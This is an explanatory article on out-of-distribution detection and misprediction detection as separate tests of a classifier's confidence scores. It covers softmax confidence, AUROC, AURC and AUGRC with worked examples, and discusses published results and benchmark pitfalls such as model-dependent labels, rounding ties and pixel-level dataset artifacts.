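# Out-of-distribution detection and misprediction detection as tests of a classifier

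## What does each test ask about a classifier's predictions?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. A classifier can also give each answer a confidence score, which is meant to be higher when the answer deserves more trust. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection and misprediction detection are two tests of that score. OOD detection tests whether the score distinguishes inputs from the source of the training data from inputs from other sources. Misprediction detection uses only inputs from the training source and tests whether the classifier's correct answers score higher than its wrong ones.

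People who run either test usually have the same worry, that classifiers make mistakes without any outward sign. A score that warned of these mistakes would let a person or a slower program take over the doubtful cases. But the two tests measure different things, so a score can be perfect on one and worse than chance on the other, even in an example with only ten images.

### From an input to a confidence score

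The last layer of the network produces one number per class, the logit. A larger logit means stronger evidence for that class, but logits can be negative and have no fixed scale. The softmax function converts them into probabilities. If z_k is the logit of class k, the probability of that class is

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over all the classes. The results are all positive and add up to 1, and the classifier's prediction is the class with the largest one. A cat-dog classifier with a logit of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog" gives "cat" a probability of 0.88. Raise the cat logit to 4 and the probability becomes 0.98.

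*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a frog shown to a classifier whose only classes are cat and dog. The formula has no option for "neither", so the two probabilities still add up to 1, one of them is at least 0.5, and either prediction is wrong.

The simplest confidence score is the probability the classifier assigns to its predicted class, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The classifier already computes it, so no extra computation is needed. Other scores use the raw logits or measure how far the network's internal representation of an input lies from its representations of the training examples.

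To act on a score, someone has to pick a threshold. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, give the usual rule: the system outputs its prediction if the score reaches the threshold and abstains otherwise. A higher threshold stops more bad answers, and more good ones along with them. Only the order of the scores matters here. Squaring every MSP would change every number, but with a threshold squared to match, the system would accept exactly the same answers. (Whether a score of 0.8 really goes with being right 80% of the time is a separate property, calibration, and a score can have either property without the other.)

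### Where an input comes from

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. Researchers can't directly observe the distribution behind a set of photographs, so, as Guérin and colleagues describe, they count the whole test split of the training dataset, the part kept out of training, as ID. For OOD inputs, they usually use another dataset or deliberately alter the test images.

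Inputs can differ from the training data in two ways. A covariate shift changes the inputs but not their correct labels, as when a photograph is blurred or an X-ray comes from another hospital's scanner. A driving system trained in daylight, for example, may handle familiar objects worse at night. A new-class shift, which many papers call a semantic shift, introduces inputs that belong to none of the classifier's classes, such as a bicycle when the system was never trained on bicycles. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as separate axes.

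Every prediction is wrong under a new-class shift, because the correct class isn't one the classifier can choose, but under a covariate shift the classifier may or may not stay accurate. Guérin and colleagues tested this by brightening the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Their network classified 93.7% of the original images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at a factor of 3 and 37.9% at a factor of 4. There is no obvious brightness at which the images become OOD, so anyone building a test has to choose one.

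Papers disagree about which kinds of shift count as out-of-distribution (OOD). In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) count a blurry dog as in-distribution (ID) because a classifier should still recognise it as a dog. Guérin and colleagues, however, list covariate shift, which includes such blurring, among the kinds of OOD data. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey of the field, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) report that most work looks only for new classes, but they make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where it can be reasonable to reject anything that departs from the training data. Taken literally, "out-of-distribution" means from a different source, which covers both new classes and covariate shift. To interpret an OOD result, a reader needs to know which kind of shift the paper used.

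Inputs from new classes are called near OOD if they closely resemble the training data and far OOD if they plainly don't. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, give the example of a classifier that tells apes from bears. A meerkat is near OOD because it is a new animal in the same sort of picture, while a house number is far OOD. They also complain that "near" is misleading, since an ape of a breed missing from the training set is nearer still, and tests for new classes leave it out. In the CIFAR-10 benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, the near group contains photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples, and the far group contains digits, textures and scenery. For ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, they could not separate near from far by meaning, so they used how difficult each dataset was for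 existing detectors.

### Two labels for the same prediction

Both tests attach a yes-or-no label to each scored prediction and check whether the scores separate the yeses from the noes, but the label means something different in each test.

In OOD detection, the label records which dataset the input came from, so it is the same for every classifier. In misprediction detection, the label records whether the classifier being tested was right about the input, so replacing or retraining the network will change some of the labels. Jaeger and colleagues define both labels formally and show that the standard measure of success has the same formula in both tests, apart from the label.

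If the classifier labels a photograph of a dog from the test split as a cat, the photograph should get a high score in OOD detection because it is ID, but a low score in misprediction detection because the prediction is wrong. The frog image should get a low score in OOD detection and is not used in misprediction detection.

The correctness label also works on data from another source, if the right answers are known. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) uses it to test whether several scores rank correct decisions above failures at a hospital new to the classifier. The wider task of flagging wrong predictions, whatever their cause, is called failure detection. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) points out that some recent work uses "OOD detection" to mean failure detection, while the older and larger part of the field uses it to mean detecting new classes.

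### Counting pairs

Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a score separates two groups. If a classifier is right 95% of the time, a detector that accepts every prediction as correct is also right 95% of the time, without detecting any mispredictions.

The usual measure is AUROC. Take every pair that consists of one member from the group that should score high and one from the group that should score low, and count the pairs in which the scores are in the right order:

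AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) equals the probability that a random member of the first group scores higher than a random member of the second. It is 1 for a score that separates the groups perfectly, 0.5 for a score that carries no information, and below 0.5 for a score that tends to rank the second group higher. The curve plots the share of the first group that scores above a threshold against the share of the second group that does, for every possible threshold. AUROC therefore measures the ranking as a whole, without requiring a choice of threshold.

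AUROC-f (f for failure) measures how well a score separates correct predictions from wrong ones, and AUROC-OOD measures how well it separates in-distribution (ID) inputs from out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Studies of misprediction also use AURC, which depends on the classifier's error rate as well as on how the score ranks its predictions.

Now suppose a cat-dog classifier receives ten images. Six are ID photographs of cats and dogs, of which it gets four right and two wrong. The other four show other things, a frog and a bicycle among them. Two confidence scores, A and B, rate the ten predictions:

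| Images | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| ID, correct | 0.99, 0.97, 0.93, 0.80 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 |
| ID, wrong | 0.90, 0.60 | 0.95, 0.85 |
| OOD | 0.95, 0.70, 0.65, 0.55 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |

Misprediction detection does not use the bottom row. Pairing each of the four correct predictions with each of the two wrong ones gives eight pairs. Under score A, the correct predictions at 0.99, 0.97 and 0.93 score higher than both mistakes, which puts six pairs in the right order. The correct prediction at 0.80 scores higher than the mistake at 0.60 but lower than the one at 0.90. That adds a seventh pair, so the AUROC-f is 7/8. Under score B, the only pair in the right order is 0.9 against 0.85, so the AUROC-f is 1/8.

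For OOD detection, the top two rows merge into one group of six ID images, which form 24 pairs with the four OOD images. Score A misorders six of these pairs. The OOD image at 0.95 outscores four of the ID images, and the OOD images at 0.70 and 0.65 each outscore the ID image at 0.60. Score A's AUROC-OOD is therefore 18/24. Score B ranks every ID image above every OOD image, so its AUROC-OOD is 24/24.

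| Score | AUROC-f | AUROC-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7/8 = 0.875 | 18/24 = 0.75 |
| B | 1/8 = 0.125 | 24/24 = 1 |

Score A is therefore better at misprediction detection, and score B is better at OOD detection. With a threshold of 0.5, score B rejects all four OOD images, including the frog and the bicycle, but accepts both mistakes about cats and dogs. It rejects those mistakes only with a threshold above 0.95, which rejects every image. With a threshold of 0.92, score A rejects both mistakes, but it also rejects one correct prediction and accepts one OOD image.

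Score A could be a maximum softmax probability (MSP), but Score B could not, because with two classes the top probability is never below 0.5. Score B is more like a measure of how closely an image resembles the training photographs, which may have little to do with whether the classifier chose correctly between cat and dog.

The same table shows how one set of labels depends on the model. If another classifier had produced the same scores in column A, but was wrong about the ID images at 0.99 and 0.60 and right about the other ID images, only four of the eight pairs would be in order and the AUROC-f would drop to 0.5. The AUROC-OOD would still be 18/24. Jaeger and colleagues use a similar thought experiment, in which three identical sets of scores have very different AUROC-f values because the classifiers that produced them made different mistakes.

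### One baseline for both tests

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) introduced both tests in the form that most later work has used. It proposed MSP as a baseline for each and tried it on images, text and speech.

"A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks" criticizes treating the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the literal probability that a prediction is correct. A network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91% on random noise and 86% on the digits it got wrong. The paper suggests that this is partly due to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities.

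Yet the ranking was good. In the noise experiment the AUROC-OOD was 90%, because real digits usually scored higher still. That is the paper's main finding, and it explains why a number that nobody should take at face value became the standard baseline. Some of their results, with AUROC in percent:

| Training data | Correct vs wrong | ID vs OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 97 | 85 (typeface characters), 90 (Gaussian noise) |
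| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 93 | 95 (scenes), 97 (Gaussian noise) |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 87 | 91 (scenes), 88 (Gaussian noise) |
| IMDB (film reviews, positive or negative) | 82 | 95 (product reviews) |
| Wall Street Journal (parts of speech) | 96 | 80 (tweets), 61 (blogs) |

For the images, the two columns are fairly close. For text they differ more, and neither is consistently higher. The film-review classifier was better at telling film reviews from product reviews than at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The newspaper tagger separated its mistakes from its correct answers almost perfectly but could barely distinguish blog posts from newspaper text. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute its score of 61 on blog posts to blogs being written much like newspapers, which is plausible. This also means that the size of an OOD result depends heavily on the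 choice of OOD data.

Several of these comparisons would not count as OOD detection under the narrower, new-class convention. A product review is still positive or negative, so a classifier trained on film reviews may well get it right. In the speech experiments, Hendrycks and Gimpel added a network component and trained it to tell clean recordings from noisy ones. On speech with airport noise in the background, MSP had an AUROC-OOD of 75% and the new component reached 100%. But the noise hardly affected the classifier's accuracy. It got 29.69% of the short slices of sound wrong on the ordinary test recordings and 30.43% on the distorted ones. Detecting the noisy recordings perfectly would therefore be close to useless for finding mistakes, though Hendrycks and Gimpel saw a use for it, since one may want to know that conditions have changed even when accuracy has barely dropped.

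Research on the two tasks diverged after 2016, though both started from the MSP baseline. The survey by Yang and colleagues traces research on OOD detection back to it, and Shin and Kim still call it the canonical baseline for predicting failures. Jaeger and colleagues found largely separate fields, each with its own way of evaluating methods. They name three closely related techniques that nobody had compared before, one from OOD detection and two from work on classifiers' mistakes. Four years later, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, describe much the same situation, with separate benchmarks, specialised algorithms and research communities.

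*Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) describes the routine test for OOD detectors. Researchers fit a score on ID data, then report how well it separates that data from several OOD datasets, sorted into near and far. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tests misprediction detection instead. A network trained on CIFAR-10 made 708 mistakes on 10,000 test images, which gives about 6.6 million pairs of a correct and a wrong prediction. MSP gave the correct prediction the higher score in 92.3% of those pairs. The system is named for its original aim of guarding against distribution shift, but every image in the experiment came from CIFAR-10, and Gogulapati warns that the results are not evidence about detecting a shift.

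## How is a ranking by trust scored when all the data come from one source?

Misprediction detection uses a fixed classifier's predictions on the test split. Each prediction is recorded with its trust score and whether it was right. The predictions are sorted from most to least trusted, then the least trusted is removed one at a time until a single prediction remains. After each removal, accuracy is computed on the predictions that are left. If the score is useful, accuracy rises as predictions are removed.

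AUROC-f measures the order of that list, but it ignores how many mistakes the classifier makes. Anyone who plans to act on the predictions needs to know how many answers they can keep and how many of those will be wrong. Coverage and selective risk measure these two things at a given threshold:

coverage = accepted predictions / all predictions

selective risk = wrong accepted predictions / accepted predictions

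At full coverage, the selective risk is simply the classifier's error rate. Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve, and the area under this curve (AURC) is the selective risk averaged over all coverage levels. If R_k is the selective risk when the system accepts only the k most trusted of n predictions, then

AURC = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_n) / n

and lower is better. In the ten-image example from the previous section, only the six ID photographs of cats and dogs count. Score A puts the two mistakes in fourth and sixth place, and score B puts them in first and third.

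| Predictions accepted | Risk, score A | Risk, score B | Risk, perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 |
| 6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| AURC | 0.131 | 0.567 | 0.089 |

All three columns end at 1/3 because the score doesn't change the predictions. A random order would give an AURC of 1/3 on average, so score B is worse than dropping predictions at random. Even the perfect order has an AURC above zero, because the two mistakes are eventually accepted. An AURC therefore means little without the error rate. Here 0.089 is the best possible value, but it would be very poor for a classifier that is wrong 1% of the time, since a random order would give 0.01 on average.

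### The distance from a perfect order

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, study how far selective classifiers, which can decline to answer, fall short of a perfect order. A perfect order puts all the correct predictions first, so a classifier with accuracy a on the whole test set would have accuracy 1 at every coverage c up to a, and a/c beyond that. The gap at a given coverage is this ideal accuracy minus the actual one. For score A the gap is 1/4 with four predictions accepted and zero with five. The average gap over all coverage levels equals the AURC minus the AURC of a perfect order. This difference is called the excess AURC, and it is 0.042 for score A and 0.478 for score B.

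Rabanser and Papernot show that five terms together bound the gap:

- Some inputs are ambiguous. If a blurred photograph could equally well be a cat or a dog, no score computed from the photograph can tell whether the classifier's guess matches the label.
- The network may be too simple for the task, and so get inputs wrong that a better one would get right.
- The score may put predictions in the wrong order, even given what the input reveals about their chance of being correct.
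- A finite test set adds random error, which shrinks with the square root of its size.
- Imperfect training and changes in the data account for the rest.

Only the ranking term measures the ordering, so part of a large gap may come from the classifier or the labels. A better score could not remove that part.

Calibration does little to improve the ranking term, although people often expect it to help. Any strictly increasing change to the scores, such as squaring them, leaves their order and every number in the table above unchanged. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) states that monotone calibration cannot reduce the gap. Rabanser and Papernot write more cautiously that its impact is limited. One reason for the caution is temperature scaling, a common calibration method that divides all the logits by a constant before the softmax. With three or more classes, this can swap the order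 of some predictions, because the top probability depends on all the competing logits and not just on the nearest one. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, only calibration methods that also used the network's internal features improved the order much.

### The Trust Score

One source of extra information is the training data. The Trust Score, from Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, checks the classifier's answer against the training examples closest to the input. Before any testing, the method goes through each class and discards a chosen fraction of its examples, those in the sparsest regions, since they may be outliers. For a new input it then computes

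Trust Score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

where the distance to a class is the distance to its closest remaining example. Suppose a photograph lies 2 units from the nearest cat and 6 from the nearest dog. If the classifier answers "cat", the Trust Score is 3, and if it answers "dog", the score is 1/3. The distances can come from the raw input or from one of the network's internal layers.

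Jiang and colleagues tested the score much as described above, measuring how many of the predictions above each percentile of the score were correct and how many of the least trusted were wrong. On five standard datasets of low or medium dimension, with neural networks, random forests and logistic regression, the Trust Score consistently beat the classifier's own confidence. It did much less well on images, with little or no improvement for handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10. They call the CIFAR-100 result "essentially a negative result". They also trained a network on a small digits dataset for longer and longer, and the Trust Score's lead shrank as the network's accuracy rose.

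The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions about the data, a high Trust Score means that the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low one means that it probably disagrees. But even the best possible classifier can get ambiguous inputs wrong. Jiang and colleagues say that the theorem is about spotting unreasonable decisions and does not guarantee that the score will predict errors.

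### TRUST

Harikumar and Rana (2025), in *TRUST*, also use distance, but they avoid searching the training data. They assume that a large network arranges its training examples in small, well-separated clusters, and that an input far from the centre of its cluster deserves less trust. Finding the true centre would mean mapping the whole training set, so they estimate it by altering the input:

1. The classifier predicts a class y for the image x.
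2. An optimiser looks for a change Δx that makes the classifier as sure as possible of y while altering the image as little as possible. It minimises L(x + Δx, y) + λ‖Δx‖₁, where L is the classifier's loss for class y and the second term, the total size of the pixel changes weighted by λ, keeps the change sparse.
3. The altered image stands in for the centre of the cluster. The TRUST score is the cosine similarity between the network's final-layer features for the original and the altered image.

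A score near 1 means the original was already close to what the network treats as a typical member of the class. Step 2 uses the predicted class whether or not it is correct. If the classifier has called a dog a cat, the optimiser makes the picture more cat-like, and the method relies on this changing the features more than it would for a real cat.

The main results give the accuracy, in percent, of the most trusted share of predictions. The "Dropout" baseline runs a network 50 times with randomly chosen units switched off, averages the outputs, and ranks predictions with more uncertain averages as less trusted. LogitNorm is a training method that limits the size of the logits.

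| Data and method | Top 20% | Top 40% | Top 60% | Top 80% | All | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 98.15 | 98.08 | 97.95 | 97.88 | 89.0 | 0.024 |
| CIFAR-10, TRUST | 100.0 | 99.98 | 99.65 | 98.19 | 92.06 | 0.011 |
| CIFAR-10, LogitNorm | 99.95 | 99.75 | 99.38 | 98.53 | 94.36 | 0.009 |
| CIFAR-10, LogitNorm with TRUST | 99.95 | 99.95 | 99.82 | 99.21 | 94.36 | 0.006 |
| CAMELYON-17, dropout | 87.03 | 81.93 | 85.61 | 87.77 | 85.24 | 0.14 |
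| CAMELYON-17, TRUST | 93.46 | 90.41 | 88.25 | 85.86 | 83.52 | 0.10 |
| TinyImageNet, dropout | 88.57 | 92.88 | 94.29 | 94.29 | 81.71 | 0.09 |
| TinyImageNet, TRUST | 100.0 | 97.14 | 93.33 | 85.36 | 76.29 | 0.07 |
| ImageNet, TRUST | 92.20 | 88.75 | 87.17 | 86.52 | 85.62 | 0.11 |

In every TRUST row, accuracy rises as coverage falls. In the dropout rows for CAMELYON-17 (images of lymph-node tissue) and TinyImageNet (a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes), accuracy sometimes falls when the least trusted predictions are removed.

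The cleanest comparison is between the two LogitNorm rows. The accuracy on the full set is the same, so both scores have the same number of mistakes to find, and adding TRUST cuts the AURC from 0.009 to 0.006. (With a large test set, a perfect order has an AURC of (1 − a) + a ln a, which is about 0.002 at this accuracy.)

The other comparisons are weaker. The dropout networks differ in accuracy from the networks they are compared with, so they make different mistakes. The table also omits the most obvious baseline, the plain maximum softmax probability (MSP) of the ordinary network. In the much larger study by Jaeger and colleagues, plain MSP reached an AURC of 0.0056 on CIFAR-10 with a network that was 94.3% accurate, about the same as the best row above. The architecture and test split were different, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that TRUST may add little to a good baseline.

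Harikumar and Rana also tried SIRC, which adds other information to a softmax score. On CIFAR-10, where the classifier's accuracy was 92.06%, SIRC's AURCs ranged from 0.076 to 0.083, while a random order would give 0.079. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that MSP alone ranked mistakes well on CIFAR-10, as did Gogulapati, so a fault in this baseline seems more likely than a real failure of SIRC.

The choice of data also limits what can be concluded from the results. For TinyImageNet, Harikumar and Rana kept only the classes on which the network was at least 60% accurate. For ImageNet, they picked 100 classes at random from those with 80–90% accuracy and reported no results for competing methods. These results may not carry over to harder classes, where a warning would be most useful. The CAMELYON-17 test images come from a hospital that supplied no training data, so that pair of rows measures failure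 detection under covariate shift rather than on data from one source.

The TinyImageNet results also show that a method with a better AURC can be less accurate on the share of predictions a user wants to keep. TRUST has the better AURC, but when 80% of the predictions are kept, 94% of them are correct with the dropout network and only 85% with TRUST.

Computing a TRUST score can take several seconds per image, and Harikumar and Rana accept that this rules out real-time use. However, they ran 10,000 optimisation steps on each image, and their supplementary results suggest that far fewer would be enough. After 10 steps on CIFAR-10, the accuracies at 40%, 60% and 80% coverage were already within 0.2 percentage points of the final ones.

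### A method can change its own test

The differing dropout networks are an example of a more general problem. Many confidence methods change how the classifier learns or makes predictions. This also changes which predictions are correct, so each method is scored against different correctness labels. Jaeger and colleagues count this among the main faults of the usual protocol, because AUROC-f can improve when the classifier gets worse.

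Choosing between classifiers by AUROC-f alone can favor the worse one, as the six photographs show. Score A's AUROC-f is 7/8 because the mistake at 0.90 outranks the correct prediction at 0.80. If a new training method left the scores unchanged but made the classifier get the image at 0.80 wrong too, all three correct predictions would outrank all three mistakes, and the AUROC-f would rise to 1. But accuracy would fall from 4/6 to 3/6, and the AURC would worsen from 0.131 to 0.192.

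Jaeger and colleagues found a milder version of this in published work. ConfidNet is an extra network, trained on top of a classifier, that estimates how much probability the classifier gives to the true class. The original paper reported that it beat Monte Carlo dropout, which averages the softmax outputs of many runs with random units switched off and takes the top averaged probability as the score. Jaeger and colleagues confirmed the AUROC-f result. But the averaging also made the classifier more accurate. On the CIFAR-100 test split:

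| Method | Accuracy (%) | AUROC-f (%) | AURC × 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfidNet | 73.3 | 88.9 | 72.7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 75.5 | 87.5 | 67.0 |
| Plain MSP | 75.1 | 87.4 | 70.2 |

ConfidNet is better at ranking its own classifier's mistakes, but that classifier makes more of them. By AURC, ConfidNet comes last of the three, behind MSP. The same reversal appears on CIFAR-10, though the differences there are tiny (5.32 for ConfidNet against 5.23 for dropout). ConfidNet's ranking result still holds, though. If the classifier is already in use and its predictions must stay fixed, all scores are tested on the same mistakes, and AUROC-f is a fair way to choose between them.

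### Ties made by rounding

MSP also loses information to rounding. When one logit is far larger than the others, the top probability is so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1. The usual 32-bit format has no number between about 0.99999994 and 1, so a lead of around 17 over the other logits is enough for this to happen. All the predictions stored as 1 are then tied, and MSP can't rank them by how much trust they deserve.

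Jaeger and colleagues came across this when they stored logits in 16-bit format to save disk space and saw the ranking get worse. Going back to 32 bits did not fully cure it. For a vision transformer, a type of large image network, that was 98.8% accurate on CIFAR-10:

| Number format | AUROC-f (%) | AURC × 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 94.9 | 0.95 |
| 32-bit | 85.9 | 3.48 |
| 16-bit | 69.3 | 7.61 |

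The network, its predictions and its accuracy are the same in all three rows. At 32 bits, the rounding error rate was 82%. The smaller convolutional network had less extreme logits, and its AUROC-f on the same data was 93.7% at both 32 and 64 bits. So the problem is worst for very confident, very accurate networks, and a new score could look much better than MSP simply because its inventors computed MSP at the default precision. The remedy is to convert the logits to 64 bits, or scale them down, before applying the softmax.

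Ties also matter for AURC, because a threshold must accept or reject all tied predictions together. Jaeger and colleagues found that an earlier program for computing AURC treated tied predictions as if they had an order, which added noise to the result. Another program let the risk drop to zero after the last point of the curve, which made any method that gave its top score to many predictions look better than it was. They corrected both errors in their own version.

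### Which mistakes count most in AURC?

In 2022, Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main measure for failure detection. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024), three of them joined Traub, Bungert and colleagues in arguing against AURC because of how heavily it weights mistakes near the top of the list.

A mistake in first place is part of the accepted set at every coverage level, and when coverage is low it has few other predictions to dilute it. In general, a mistake in place t adds

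(1/n) × (1/t + 1/(t+1) + … + 1/n)

to the AURC. In the six-photograph example, the mistake that score B puts first accounts for 0.408 of its total of 0.567. In a test set of 10,000, a mistake in first place adds about 14 times as much as one in the middle of the list.

AURC can rank two systems in the opposite order from accuracy and AUROC-f. Suppose two systems each make 20 predictions, ranked from most to least confident. The first makes two mistakes, ranked 1st and 20th, and the second makes three, ranked 9th, 10th and 11th. The first is more accurate (90% against 85%) and has a slightly better AUROC-f (0.50 against 0.47), but its AURC is worse (0.182 against 0.116) because its most confident prediction is wrong. Traub and colleagues give a similar example and argue that a measure should never get worse when accuracy or ranking improves and the other stays the same.

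Traub and colleagues found a real case on CIFAR-10. One method, Deep Gamblers, had higher accuracy and a better ranking than a dropout-based score, but a worse AURC. Four of its 446 mistakes caused the first four peaks in its risk curve, up to a coverage of about 27%. When Traub and colleagues looked at the most confident mistakes of both methods, they found images that were highly ambiguous or had the wrong label, so some of the mistakes that AURC weighted heavily were not the classifier's errors.

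Their alternative replaces selective risk with generalised risk, which divides the number of wrong accepted predictions by the number of all predictions, including the rejected ones. The area under the resulting curve, AUGRC, depends only on accuracy and AUROC-f:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC-f) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)²

This measure equals the chance that, of two predictions drawn at random, the first is wrong and ranks above the second. Lower is better, and the highest possible value is ½. The first term comes from imperfect ranking. The second comes from the mistakes themselves and remains even when the ranking is perfect. Moving a mistake up one place now raises the measure by the same amount anywhere in the list. Of the two systems with 20 predictions, the first now does better, with 0.050 against 0.079. For the six photographs, score A gets 0.083 and score B gets 0.25.

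The formula also explains the ConfidNet result. On CIFAR-100, with all values multiplied by 1,000, ConfidNet's ranking term is 21.7 and Monte Carlo dropout's is 23.1, so ConfidNet is slightly better at ranking. But its term for the mistakes themselves is 35.6, compared with 30.0 for dropout. Traub and colleagues report totals of 57.5 for ConfidNet and 53.1 for dropout, so dropout scores better on AUGRC, as it did on AURC.

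The choice of measure can change which methods rank highest. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 methods on six datasets by each measure, and the top three differed between measures on five of the six. The rankings were stable enough across 500 random resamples of each test set that chance is an unlikely explanation.

How much this counts against AURC depends on the intended use. A clinic that plans to automate only the surest 10% of its decisions has good reason to care most about mistakes at the top of the ranking, and selective risk at 10% coverage is more informative for that purpose than either average. The case for AUGRC is strong when comparing methods with no particular threshold in mind. Most published results still use AURC.

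### No unfamiliar inputs

None of these measures depends on how a score treats an input from outside the classifier's classes, because the test set contains no such input. The Trust Score, for example, is a ratio of distances, so it can be the same for inputs near the training data and far from it. An ordinary photograph of a cat might be 2 units from the nearest cat and 6 from the nearest dog, which gives a score of 3 if the classifier calls it a cat. A picture of a bicycle could be 200 units from the nearest cat and 600 from the nearest dog, and it would get the same score if the classifier called it a cat.

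At the earlier threshold of 0.92, score A accepts three of the six cat and dog photographs (50% coverage). All three are classified correctly, so the selective risk is zero. Score A also accepts one OOD image, and counting that as an error raises the risk to one in four.

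## What does a benchmark built from several datasets measure?

An OOD benchmark includes inputs for which the classifier has no right answer. Misprediction detection leaves these inputs out, but a classifier in use will receive them.

The benchmark is also easy to reuse because its labels don't depend on the classifier and no predictions need checking. Unlike in misprediction detection, a training method can't improve its result by changing which predictions are correct. This let Zhang and colleagues compare about 40 methods on common data in OpenOOD v1.5. But if the label records only the source, a score can do well by detecting any difference between the sources, even one unrelated to unfamiliar objects.

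### The OpenOOD line-up

To build a benchmark, researchers take one dataset as ID and several others as OOD. OpenOOD v1.5 uses these combinations for two of its ID datasets:

| ID dataset | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

SVHN contains house numbers, Textures contains patterned surfaces, Places365 contains scenes, and the iNaturalist images show plants. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 categories of ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection that includes ImageNet's 1,000 classes. People checked the images in NINCO and OpenImage-O by hand for ImageNet objects.

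The classifier learns only from the ID training images. The tester then scores the ID test images (9,000 for CIFAR-100, 45,000 for ImageNet) and all the images in each OOD dataset, computes an AUROC-OOD for each OOD dataset, and averages the results within the near group and the far group. Many scores have settings to tune, so OpenOOD also sets aside some ID and OOD images for tuning. The OOD images for tuning share no classes with the OOD test images.

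Near-OOD data is supposed to be harder to detect than far-OOD data. This is true by construction for ImageNet, because its OOD datasets were grouped by measured difficulty. The OOD datasets for CIFAR-100 were grouped by content, so the far group can be harder. On CIFAR-100, MSP had an AUROC-OOD of 80.3% on the near group and 77.8% on the far group.

### The false positive rate at 95% true positives

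Most papers also report a measure at a single threshold, the false positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95). If ID is the positive class, the tester sets the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of the ID images, then measures the share of OOD images that it also accepts. A lower FPR95 is better.

In the ten-image example, accepting at least 95% of the six ID images means accepting all six. Score B can do this with a threshold of 0.60, which accepts no OOD images, so its FPR95 is 0%. Score A also needs a threshold of 0.60, but this accepts three of the four OOD images, so its FPR95 is 75%.

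Some papers, including OpenOOD v1.5, make OOD the positive class instead. FPR95 is then the share of ID images that the system wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD images. With score A, catching all four OOD images requires a threshold above 0.95, which rejects four of the six ID images, so FPR95 becomes 67%. AUROC is the same in both conventions if the score's direction is also reversed. FPR95 figures from two papers are comparable only if both use the same convention.

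Two OOD datasets can look about equally hard by AUROC and very different by FPR95. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested a large ImageNet classifier with 21 scores. The best AUROC was 84.2% on the paper's own OOD set and 83.3% on the older IN1k-OOD, but the best FPR95 was 65.0% on the paper's set and 48.2% on IN1k-OOD. The paper treats ID as the positive class when computing FPR95, so even with the best score, the system accepted about two thirds of the paper's OOD images.

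### Telling datasets apart by their pixels

Early benchmarks for CIFAR-10 included OOD datasets that a program could detect from pixel values alone, without recognising what the pictures showed. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, fitted a mixture of three bell curves to the pixel values of CIFAR-10 and used the likelihood of a new image's pixels as the score. They measured average precision, which is 100% for a perfect ranking; for a random ranking, it roughly equals the share of OOD images in the test. This crude score reached 99.0% on a resized version of Tiny ImageNet and 99.8% on a resized version of LSUN, a set of scenes. When they instead held out CIFAR-10's own classes one at a time and treated them as OOD, average precision dropped to 11.2%, compared with about 10% for guessing.

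Tack and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, found that the resized images contained visible artificial noise from broken image operations. A score based only on image smoothness could detect this noise, but it stopped working when they repaired the datasets. *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the noise to nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies single pixels instead of blending neighbouring ones. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) varied only the resizing method and found that existing detectors had unusually low false positive rates with nearest-neighbour resizing.

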